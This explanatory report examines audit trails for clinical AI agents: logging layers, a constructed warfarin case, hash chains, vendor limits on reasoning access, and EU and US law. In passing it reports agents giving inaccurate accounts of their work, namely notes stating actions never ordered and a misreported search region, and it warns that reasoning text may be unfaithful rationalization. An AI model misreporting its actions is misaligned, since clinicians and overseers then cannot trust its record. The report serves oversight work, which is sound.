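# Audit trails of AI reasoning in medicine: what they record, who reviews them, and whether they support learning from errors

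## Clinical AI agents and why their work is recorded

A clinical AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to work through a medical task in several steps, choosing which information to fetch and which actions to take. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. Most of the information comes from the electronic health record, the database in which a hospital keeps a patient's notes, test results, medicines and orders. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) defines an agent as a system that follows a patient over time and prepares or carries out actions within limits that people have set. An agent therefore differs from a chatbot, which answers questions, and from a conventional alert, which fires when a value crosses a preset threshold.

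Such a system may take dozens of steps before a clinician sees any result, so many writers on clinical agents want each one to leave an audit trail. This is the complete record of the agent's work on a case, stored for others to examine later. The surrounding software writes part of the trail, such as the inputs, outputs and their times. The model writes another part, called the reasoning text or chain of thought, which is its own account of how it reached a decision.

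### How one work-up runs

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists. The patients' records, de-identified and slightly altered, are on a server with the same kind of interface that commercial record systems use. The agent starts from a written instruction that gives its role, the patient, the date and what it has to deliver. It then makes a tool call, which is a request to other software, such as a search for laboratory results. The server returns the result, the surrounding program adds it to the history of the case, and the model receives that whole history before it produces the next call. The model may also write reasoning text at each turn. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer or reaches 100 turns.

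To investigate poor kidney function, for example, an agent might search for earlier blood tests, find that the decline is recent, check the medication orders for a drug that could explain it, order a repeat test and write a note for the physician. Some of the fourteen tools in *PhysicianBench* only read the record, while others let the agent add to it by prescribing a drug, requesting a scan or referring the patient. A task takes 27 tool calls on average.

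The model works only from the parts of the chart that its own queries return. Liu and colleagues remark that clinicians also find their way around a chart this way. When a search for a drug returns nothing, the patient may not be taking it, or nobody may have entered it where the agent looked.

The best of the twelve models in the test, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt, but only 28% when it had to succeed in all three of three runs. The models date from spring 2026, and later ones may do better. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a stomach-acid medicine that the chart plainly listed. Both it and GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote the correct action in the note but never created the order. Liu and colleagues could find such mismatches because their software kept every response, tool call and result, and they compared what the agent had written with the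 resulting record.

### How medicine already reconstructs decisions

Hospitals could review past decisions long before they had AI. In the clinician's note, a doctor or nurse records what they found, what they concluded and what they plan to do. Colleagues who take over the patient's care rely on the note, and if something goes wrong, it is often the main evidence of what the clinician was thinking.

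At a morbidity and mortality conference, clinicians review a bad outcome step by step to learn from it. Usually a member of the team that treated the patient presents the case, and colleagues ask what the team knew at each point and why it acted as it did.

Root cause analysis is a structured inquiry into how an adverse event happened and what should change. Investigators build a timeline from records and interviews, and look beyond the last person who made a mistake to the staffing, software or handover problems that allowed it.

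All of these depend on people who were there to answer questions, and their answers are imperfect. Zohny, in *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?*, points out that much clinical judgment rests on tacit expertise and mental shortcuts that clinicians find hard to explain. He contrasts this with AMIE, a Google system for clinical conversations, which writes out its reasoning step by step and cites the guidelines behind its recommendations. He argues that this makes its care easier to audit than a human doctor's in some respects. He also warns that some of the text may be justification written after the fact, a doubt serious enough to need separate treatment.

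A physician at a morbidity and mortality conference can recall a detail that never reached the chart, but an agent has no memory of the case beyond what the software stored. Staff can put new questions to the model behind the agent, but its reply will be new text produced under new conditions. Reviewers therefore rely more on an agent's audit trail than on a physician's note.

### What people expect a trail to provide

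In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) name three purposes of an audit trail, which recur throughout this literature. The trail should let a clinician understand and validate the agent's reasoning before acting on it, ensure accountability when a patient comes to harm, and support quality improvement by exposing recurring errors.

An audit trail has several uses, and each requires something quite different from the record. A clinician who has to approve an order needs a short summary, at that moment, of what the agent relied on and what it did not find. Someone investigating a complaint two years later needs a complete record, assurance that nobody has altered it, and the name of whoever approved the step. A quality team needs many trails in a comparable form, along with the patients' outcomes. A log of 27 tool calls may be excellent evidence in a dispute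 but nearly useless to a busy physician. Proposals for audit trails tend to list these uses as though one record would serve them all equally well.

### What the proposals ask hospitals to log

Dinc and Ardic propose the most extensive records. They want diagnostic agents to have "audit trails documenting the agent's reasoning path" for later review and learning. They say the trail should include the data sources, the intermediate steps, the guidelines the agent consulted, how facts about the patient influenced the recommendation, the alternatives the agent rejected, and the point at which human review began. Documentation should also separate what the agent initiated from what a clinician approved, since in their view accountability stays with the clinician. Their article is a viewpoint, and they describe its clinical examples as illustrations. They did not test whether such a trail can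 be produced reliably or whether it helps anyone.

Thongprayoon and colleagues, writing about kidney care, focus on how hospitals use the record. They want every action that an agent takes or supports to be traceable to a specific system state and decision point. This matters in dialysis and transplant care, where an outcome may emerge slowly and across several teams. They also want institutions to review the agent's performance after adverse events and near misses. The review should cover the agent's reasoning, the timing of its actions, its interactions with clinicians, and whether it escalated when it should have. They too acknowledge that there are still few pilots and prospective trials.

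*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most concrete design, a protocol called MedLog. Hospitals already keep timestamped logs of what users do in the electronic health record, but these logs do not capture the use of AI models. MedLog is modeled on the standard event logs that computer systems have long kept. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields: a header, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal artifacts, the outputs, later outcomes, and feedback from users. An identifier links the records of a single run, so that a reader can follow an agent from step to step.

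Reasoning text belongs in the internal artifacts field, which is optional. A hospital might fill this field continuously, for a random sample of cases, or only when a case looks risky, partly because detailed traces take up storage and expose sensitive material. The published proposals disagree about whether auditability requires the reasoning. Dinc and Ardic consider auditability incomplete without it, while Noori and colleagues treat it as an addition to a core record of inputs, outputs and outcomes.

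Their own trials, which ran MedLog in four deployments in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States, give some support to the second view. At an intensive care unit in Bern, the records showed that a model's risk scores fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as laboratory results grew older, even in patients who were about to deteriorate. A clinician could easily have mistaken the falling score for a sign of improvement. The researchers found this without reasoning text, because the Bern model is a statistical predictor that writes none. However, three of the four deployments used such predictors. Only the one in San Diego used a language model in a multi-step workflow, and its job was to extract data for reports on sepsis care. The trials therefore provide little evidence about what reasoning text would add for an agent that proposes treatment.

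### Which agents work with real patients

Most of the agents in the research literature have not been used to care for real patients. Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, searched four databases in November 2025 for healthcare agents with built-in explanations and found nine that met their criteria. All nine produced explanations as text, typically step-by-step reasoning. None had been deployed prospectively in clinical care, and the studies seldom described structured human oversight. When Zohny wrote, AMIE had been tested only with simulated patients. *PhysicianBench* uses real patients' records, but no patient receives the care that its agents order.

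The clearest exception is in Utah, where residents have been able to ask an AI agent from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription since January 2026. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and the state has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to its contract. The agent may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a physician reviews every recommendation. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other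 9%.

That figure is encouraging, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so they had no obvious way to notice if a medicine was missing from it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined the related question of whether the pilot should depend on access to the health record that a patient's in-person provider holds.

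Human review of each renewal is meant to be temporary. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills, while eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had called for a halt. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes three more clinical pilots that Utah announced in October. One agent drafts pelvic-floor exercise plans. Another, from Nolla Health, will handle prescription treatment for mild to moderate acne. The third, from August AI, will handle refills and compare each request with data from Surescripts, an American network for prescription information. Licensed prescribers will at first review August AI's refills before they reach the patient. In later phases they will review them only afterwards, and that review will depend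 entirely on the stored record.

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has installed a general-purpose agent inside its closed network. Its developers report in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) that they are still connecting it to the electronic health record and have not yet evaluated its effects on users and their work. Clinical use of agents is therefore real but narrow. Open-ended hospital work-ups, in which an agent investigates a complaint and proposes a treatment, still appear to be mostly confined to tests.

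### A constructed case

The following case is constructed. It describes no real patient, hospital or product.

A 74-year-old woman comes to a hospital with a urinary infection. She takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, prescribed by a clinic elsewhere. The hospital's AI agent evaluates the infection and makes a tool call for her medication list, which comes back without warfarin. The agent writes "no interacting medicines" in its reasoning text and proposes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic often used for such infections. A physician reads the proposal and signs the order. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, an interaction pharmacists know well, and days later the woman bleeds.

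No single step in this sequence looks careless. The agent did look for other medicines, and what it wrote matches the hospital's list but is wrong about the patient. When Claude Opus 4.6 denied a medicine that was in the chart, anyone could see the contradiction by comparing its statement with the chart. Here, comparing the reasoning text with the hospital's list would not reveal the error, because they agree.

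If the hospital took this case to its morbidity and mortality conference, the attendees would have many questions. Does the trail contain the query and the list it returned, or only the sentence the agent wrote afterwards? Did that sentence influence the order, or would the model have proposed the same antibiotic without it? If someone reran the case with warfarin on the list, would the proposal change? Could the physician have noticed in the time available that warfarin was missing, and would a second AI system have caught the omission? Who may read the trail, and does that include the patient? Who is accountable for the bleed: the physician who signed the order, the hospital that kept the list, the company that supplied the agent, or the clinic whose prescription never reached the list? What would have to change before the next patient with a prescription from elsewhere comes in?

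## What an audit trail contains

An audit trail has several layers, written by different programs and people. Reviewers can use each layer to answer some questions but not others. At the conference on the warfarin case, the first question was whether the trail included the medication query and its result, or only the sentence the agent wrote afterwards.

### The layers and their writers

The oldest layer is the access log, which records who looked at a patient's record and when. Hospitals already keep one for the electronic health record, in many countries because privacy rules require it. But if an AI agent uses a clinician's login, an investigator may be unable to tell the agent's searches from the clinician's.

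The software that runs the agent writes the execution log, which records the instructions, the model version, every tool call with its parameters, every result and the times. The log shows what the agent did and what information it received. Because the model does not write the log, a false statement by the model does not change it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes an unusually detailed audit trail for agents in general. Each event has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the version of the code, and who delegated the task. Recording the proposal, command and effects separately would help reveal orders like those in *PhysicianBench* that the agent wrote in its note but never placed.

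Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for audit records, defines it as the ability to reconstruct the chain of source documents, retrievals, transformations and model outputs behind any conclusion. The databases that supply the facts have to label each one with its source, and the agent's software has to keep those labels. A medication list, for example, may combine the hospital's own orders, pharmacy records and what the patient told a nurse. Without labels, a reader cannot tell which of these sources the list includes. *AuditWeave* reports that current audits are particularly weak at connecting an AI output to its specific inputs.

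The model's own layer, the reasoning text, records only the explanation the model gave for its decision. Designers of agents in general disagree about whether to store it, as the medical proposals do. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out. They argue that reasoning traces vary between providers and versions and raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that providers may forbid customers to log them. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes storing it. In its example of a hospital diagnostic agent, the trail holds every intermediate reasoning step so that compliance officers can later reconstruct how the agent reached a disputed diagnosis. The framework is a proposal with a validation plan but no results yet.

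*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists traceable tool use, tamper-evident logs, versioned policies and human override pathways under auditability, and puts reasoning under transparency. This division suits hospitals because an investigator can often establish what happened without first settling why the model did it. A clear record of actions also doesn't prove that the model's explanation is truthful. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents that examine tissue slides, whose intermediate actions may be easier to inspect but whose explanations, written afterwards, may still misrepresent the computation.

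Some designs add structured reasoning fields. The model writes these too, but it must fit its account into fixed categories, which makes it easier to compare many cases.

The last layer is the human response. The record system logs whether the clinician accepted, edited or overrode the proposal, and how long the proposal was open. Khan and colleagues would log each decision to approve, modify or deny, with a cryptographic signature. Bindschaedler and colleagues would also store the exact prompt that the approver saw, which is valuable because a signature means little if nobody knows what was on the screen. The time a proposal was open is harder to interpret, because a physician may leave it open for ten minutes while talking to someone else, or sign quickly after checking carefully earlier.

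### A sample trail for the warfarin case

The following entries are constructed, like the case itself. Few hospitals would have all of these layers in one place.

| Time | Layer | Writer | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:41:50 | Access log | Record system | The agent's account opens the patient's chart |
| 10:41:52 | Execution log | Agent software | Tool call: active medication orders, source "this hospital" |
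| 10:41:53 | Execution log | Agent software | Result: two entries, amlodipine and levothyroxine |
| 10:41:53 | Provenance | Record system | Both entries come from this hospital's orders; coverage excludes outside prescriptions |
| 10:42:01 | Reasoning text | Model | "Reviewed current medications. No interacting medicines. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is appropriate." |
| 10:42:01 | Structured fields | Model | Intent: check for interactions. Observation: none found. Inference: propose the antibiotic |
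| 10:42:04 | Execution log | Agent software | Draft order created for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
| 10:47:30 | Human response | Record system | Physician opens the proposal |
| 10:47:52 | Human response | Record system | Physician accepts it without edits |

Someone who reads only the reasoning text learns that the agent checked the patient's "current medications", which suggests everything she takes, and found no problem. The execution log shows that the agent requested only this hospital's own orders and received two. An investigator who knows about the warfarin can use the log to find the exact step where the agent missed it. Even without knowing about the warfarin, an investigator can see that the search left out prescriptions from elsewhere.

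This works only if the software stored the query's parameters and the whole result. An entry that read "medication check: successful" would mislead a reader as badly as the reasoning text does. The log also doesn't mention warfarin, so the investigator would still have to learn from the outside clinic, the pharmacy or the woman herself that she took it.

The relevant entry in a long trail may also be hard to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched the same synthetic events by their structured fields and by plain text. For policy checks and delegated tasks, every result from the structured search was relevant, compared with only about one in 77 text search results for policy checks and one in 13 for delegated tasks.

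### The Agent Execution Record

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes the most fully developed set of structured reasoning fields. Vispute and Kadam work at Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, where agents investigate computer failures, and they want to query hundreds of investigations at once. One of their example questions, what pattern of evidence most often comes before a wrong diagnosis, would be just as useful to a hospital quality team.

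The Agent Execution Record requires the agent to fill in three fields at every step: why it chose the action (intent), what it concluded from the result (observation), and how that conclusion changes its strategy (inference). The record also stores each version of the agent's plan with the reason for revising it, the steps that support the final verdict, the alternatives the agent rejected, a confidence score, and the chain of people and systems that gave the agent its authority.

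In one example of such a record, an agent investigates why users could not reach a database. The agent first checks whether the database's network name leads to the right addresses. It does, so the agent rules that cause out. It then finds that one of three servers has stopped accepting connections. This explains the complaint but not why the server failed, so the agent writes a second version of its plan, investigates that server, and finds that it ran out of memory. The final verdict cites steps two to four as evidence and step one only as the reason for rejecting an alternative.

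Much of the software for building agents already saves a checkpoint after each step so that an interrupted task can resume. Vispute and Kadam define the saved state at step k as S_k = (M_k, C_k, T_k), where M is the message history, C is the software's internal values, and T is the record of tool calls. They define reasoning provenance as R_k = (I_k, O_k, N_k, P_k), where I is intent, O is observation, N is inference, and P is the plan version. Their central claim is that R cannot, in general, be rebuilt faithfully from S in a form comparable across runs.

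They give three reasons. First, different intentions can produce identical states. One agent may check a server because it is next on a list and another because it noticed an error code, but the tool calls will be the same. Second, an agent can interpret the same result in different ways. Third, the model may not write down how a result changed its strategy, and when it does, the wording varies with the model and its settings. The query in the warfarin case is an example of the first problem. The agent might have fetched the medication list to look for interactions, or because its instructions require the list for every patient.

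Vispute and Kadam assume that every response from the model is available, and they accept that software could extract reasons from that text. They object that the extracted reasons would be unreliable and inconsistent in form. They warn that a reason found in saved text may be a rationalization, and they acknowledge that a reason the agent enters in a field of their own record may be one too. Recording the reason at the time ensures that the field exists and has the same form in every run, but not that its content is true.

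In the sample trail, the structured fields repeat the error from the reasoning text. They would have an advantage over the text only across many cases, where a quality team could count how often the agent recorded "none found" after searching only the hospital's own orders, and then check those patients' pharmacy records.

Vispute and Kadam offer a partial remedy for false self-reports. Three programs, which the agent cannot alter, separately record its requests to tools, its system commands and its changes to files. After each session, another program compares these records with the agent's own report and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The comparison is meant to catch errors like one from their own deployment, in which an agent reported a search in the Montreal region but sent the request to Ashburn.

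The score covers only actions, so the stated intentions and conclusions remain unchecked. In the warfarin case the score would be perfect, because the agent accurately reported a query that was too narrow. The paper describes a planned evaluation of the record but does not yet report results. Its estimate that the record uses 4 to 22 times less storage than checkpoints comes from one stylized ten-step investigation.

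### Rebuilding the links between steps

The Agent Execution Record depends on the agent's cooperation. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the chronological log that most agents already produce. This log shows the order of events but not which earlier results the agent used in each step. Neighboring steps may be unrelated, and step 20 may use a result from step 3.

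AgentTrails turns the log into a graph, a diagram in which lines connect tool calls with the data they produced or used. It collects identifying strings from each result, such as file names, web addresses and record numbers. If a later call contains one of those strings, the program links the earlier result to that call.

Some dependencies leave a less clear trace, so the program also looks for weaker signs, such as shared search terms or values, and stores these as candidates. A language model reviews the candidates and suggests changes to the graph. The program accepts only changes that are consistent with the order of events and refer to items that exist. It marks exact matches, candidates and the model's edits separately, so a reader can see how well supported each link is.

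In one demonstration, on a physics calculation, the graph showed several quantities feeding into one intermediate value, which two later calculations then used. In another, Wu and colleagues compared three runs of an agent that analyzes genetic data. The best-scoring run followed a direct path, while the others made extra calls that led away from it. A hospital might use the same comparison to see where an agent's work-ups of similar patients diverge.

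Wu and colleagues call the work preliminary. No established benchmark exists for judging whether the links are right. The weights that determine which steps count as similar still need tuning, and nobody has tested the program on very long logs or large collections. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs. They describe the first results as promising but give no figures.

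The warfarin case would probably be difficult for this method. The antibiotic order depended on a medicine's absence from the list, so there would be no name or number to match. The order would contain a drug, a dose and a patient number, none of which shows that the agent relied on the medication query. The program might suggest a link because the reasoning text mentions medications, but that link would rest on the model's own account.

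### How a hash chain reveals tampering

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone changed the trail after the bleed. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. Anyone can calculate the value again from the same text, but finding a different text with the same value is practically impossible with a good function. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

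h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the entry at position i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces end to end. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small working version that uses SHA-256, a standard hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses the word "GENESIS" instead. A verification program later recalculates the whole chain and reports the first entry that does not match.

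A toy version can be checked by hand. Suppose a three-digit number stands for each entry, the starting value is 00, and H gives the remainder after division by 97. This function would be useless for security, because anyone could find another entry with the same remainder, but the chain works the same way.

| Entry | Original number | Original hash | After the first entry is changed |
|---|---|---|---|
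| 1. The list returns two medicines | 102 | 00102 → 05 | 00103 → 06 |
| 2. The agent proposes the antibiotic | 205 | 05205 → 64 | 06205 → 94 |
| 3. The physician signs | 309 | 64309 → 95 | 94309 → 25 |

If someone later alters the first entry from 102 to 103, so that the list appears to have contained a third medicine, the first hash changes from 05 to 06, and so does every later hash change. Anyone who kept the original final value of 95 will notice that the chain now ends in 25.

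The comparison requires a copy of the final hash stored outside the log. Without one, a person with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate every hash, leaving a chain with no internal contradiction. Deleting the last entries also leaves a chain that looks valid. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a prototype that lets agents read simulated medical devices but not operate them. In this design, whoever runs the system is responsible for anchoring its audit records, which means storing such a hash where nobody can replace it unnoticed.

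Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their audit trail in a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They consider this worthwhile mainly when organizations in a dispute have not already agreed on someone they both trust. For internal audits, they say, a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough. The warfarin case might stay an internal review or turn into a dispute between the hospital, the agent's supplier and the outside clinic.

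In tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. Protecting the record against later changes added little time, storage or expense in these tests: about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and $2.30 to anchor 100,000 events.

A hash chain does not show that the entries were true or complete when the software wrote them. It would preserve the list without warfarin as well as a correct one. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not promise every event reaches the recorder, and that an attacker who controls the computer can add false entries while the chain stays intact.

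### What is commonly missing

Hospitals that use the leading commercial models often cannot record the agent's reasoning in readable form, though many proposals for audit trails assume that they can. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, customers never receive the raw reasoning of its Claude models. They can request a summary, which a different model writes, but current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text by default. The full reasoning comes back only in encrypted form, which the hospital can store and return to the model but cannot read.

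OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.5 and related models. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning, provides a summary if the developer asks for one, and can return an encrypted copy for use in later requests. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature for each thought step and an optional summary that may be empty.

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return only a summary. Summaries can also be missing when a developer has requested them. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* describes this as known behavior for the older o3 models, particularly when a request includes tools, and mentions an improved process for GPT-5. Clinical agents depend on tools, so a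 hospital should test whether summaries arrive before it relies on them.

An entry labeled "reasoning" may therefore be one model's summary of another model's text, and the hospital has no original to compare it with. With some Claude models, the entry may instead be a short progress note written for the person watching the agent. When a developer asks for summaries of the reasoning, these notes arrive in the same form, and Anthropic states that the two are indistinguishable.

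Developers might try to get around this by asking the model to explain itself in its answer. Several current Claude models may refuse requests that try to draw out their internal reasoning this way. The Agent Execution Record calls for an explanation of each step, so developers who adopt it would have to check that their wording does not trigger a refusal. Even when the model does explain itself, it writes a new explanation rather than copying its hidden reasoning.

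Hospitals can avoid the restriction by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and operate. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can handle the full reasoning of its open-weight models, and says that the company's hosted models do not offer this for now. A hospital that insists on raw reasoning may therefore have to give up the most capable commercial models. Dinc and Ardic do not discuss this drawback in their proposal, which demands a full reasoning path.

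The agent's instructions may also be hidden. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the supplier gives the model before any user's request. Moore (2026) argues in *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare* that customers of commercial agent platforms usually cannot fully inspect these prompts, the rules that route requests to different models, or the settings of agents that review other agents' work. The article is an opinion piece and documents no clinical incident. In the warfarin case, the supplier may have told the agent to consult only the hospital's own orders. If the hospital cannot read the prompt, it cannot tell whether the supplier did so or the model narrowed the query without being instructed to.

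Suppliers can also change a model, a prompt or a safeguard outside the customer's control. The software can log a version for each, as the Agent Execution Record does at the start of every investigation. The hospital can calculate a hash of program files on its own computers, but not of a model hosted elsewhere, so for that model it has only the name the supplier reports. If the supplier changes something and keeps the name, two trails can look comparable even though different systems produced them, and a decision becomes harder to repeat from its stored inputs. Moore recommends commercial models where their abilities justify the dependence, and open, locally controlled systems where the hospital needs to reproduce what happened.

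Finally, much of what clinicians do leaves no entry in any software. The physician may have asked the woman about her medicines and heard nothing about warfarin, or may have phoned a pharmacist. The trail shows only that the physician clicked accept after 22 seconds. The access log might show whether the physician had opened the medication list that morning, but a missing entry would not prove that nobody asked about her medicines. To find out, the hospital has to interview the people who were there.

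## What the law requires to be logged, and who may see it

No general rule in the European Union or the United States requires a hospital to store an AI agent's reasoning text. The rules on audit trails cover events, such as a use of the system or the opening of a chart, and leave most of the detail to suppliers and hospitals. An audit trail can therefore comply with the law and still lack the entry an investigator needs.

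### What the EU's AI Act requires a log to record

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its main duties concern systems it classifies as high-risk. They fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. In the warfarin case, the agent's supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*) requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs are meant to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to help the provider monitor it after sale, and to help the deployer monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and not for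 an agent that proposes a drug. Biometric systems must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, observes that nobody has established what an agent's records must contain for an investigator to work out which step caused a decision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's session. It contrasts the Act with a security standard from OWASP, a software security organization, under which the log of a critical action should show who approved it and when, its parameters, and its outcome.

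Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product made to that standard meets the matching legal requirements. The European standards body CEN released a draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, for comment in May 2026 and expects to publish the final version in May 2027. The international counterpart to this draft, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along, but neither was final as of June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

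The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from its logs to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The warfarin agent could pass both tests, because it was the version the hospital had bought and was doing the job the supplier had designed it for.

The draft's definition of an event is more promising because it includes an expected change that does not happen. A medication check that missed outside prescriptions could therefore count as an event. But the provider decides how much traceability the system needs, after evaluating the hazardous situations it has identified. If the provider did not identify an incomplete medication list as a hazard, the log might not show which prescriptions the check missed.

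### Who keeps the logs, and from when

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs that they control. This duty is in Article 19 for providers and in paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* for deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

Control of an agent's logs may be divided among several organizations. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log captures an agent's complete decision when several agents hold parts of the evidence. A hospital may hold the access log, while the supplier holds the execution log and the company that runs the model holds the raw reasoning. Each could keep its records for a different length of time.

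These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

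Medical devices belong to the second group. The Commission proposed taking them out of the Act's full scope, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports in *Healthcare and Life Sciences* that Parliament and the Council decided against this in May 2026. An agent that proposes treatment for individual patients would normally count as a medical device, and as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The date for such an agent is therefore August 2028. An agent that only books appointments would probably fall outside these logging duties. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so an agent built for that could face the earlier date.

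The rules for devices may change again before 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can be reduced. This power covers Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so a supplier's logging duties could become lighter while the hospital's duty to keep logs remained. The law firm Taylor Wessing says a separate proposal to revise the device laws would make them the main framework for medical AI. Parliament hopes to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU.

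The Act also exempts older systems from its high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, provided the supplier lawfully sold at least one unit of the same product model before the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An agent sold in early 2028 could therefore remain exempt for years in a private hospital. But suppliers often replace the AI models behind their agents, and if a replacement counts as a significant design change, the exemption would end quickly.

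### Oversight and the right to an explanation

Article 14 is a better argument for detailed records than Article 12. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but argues that a log cannot prove effective oversight was possible if it lacks the information needed to answer the question the overseer faced. In the warfarin case, that question was whether the medication list was complete. The physician could have answered it from one line stating that the search excluded outside prescriptions, without any reasoning text.

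*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and reads Article 12 itself as requiring logs of more than inputs, outputs and tool calls. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or check, and proposes logging each transfer of authority, each point of human review, any attempt to correct a mistake, and who owned the final decision. No regulator has adopted the paper's interpretation, which it illustrates with an invented hiring process and a Canadian dispute over an airline's chatbot. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives hospitals and other deployers similar but more practical advice. It says that an organizational chart does not prove oversight, and that deployers should be able to say who the reviewer was, what that person had the authority to decide, and what would have made them intervene.

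Article 86 entitles people to an explanation from the deployer of the role a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions and the main elements of those decisions. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It does not cover an agent that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. The woman who bled could not use Article 86 to make the hospital explain the antibiotic order, but a patient whom an AI system had ranked low in an emergency department might be able to use it to get an explanation of that decision.

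Even there, the right is weak for now. Mahale points out that Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the logging that could support an explanation isn't required until more than a year later. The Omnibus also postponed the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk, so a hospital could argue that until December 2027 no systems are high-risk and the right doesn't apply.

A log may also support more than one explanation. Mahale simulated a chain of four steps in which an early retrieval largely determined a later tool call. One method, which identifies the step at which the outcome became inevitable, selected the tool call in all 60 runs. Another, which identifies the step whose own action made the difference, selected the retrieval in 52. Both use a reasonable definition of "cause", and the Act does not require a provider to state which one it used. In the warfarin case,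 the first method would probably identify the antibiotic order and the second the medication search.

### Rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

The main American logging rule for hospitals is the audit controls standard in the Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy and security of health information. It requires hospitals and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, including the activity of a clinical agent that opens charts. The standard is meant to protect the data. It does not list the fields a log must have or require a record of the reasons for a clinical decision, whether a person or software made it. HIPAA's six-year retention rule covers security policies and other required documentation, but it is unclear how far it extends to raw logs.

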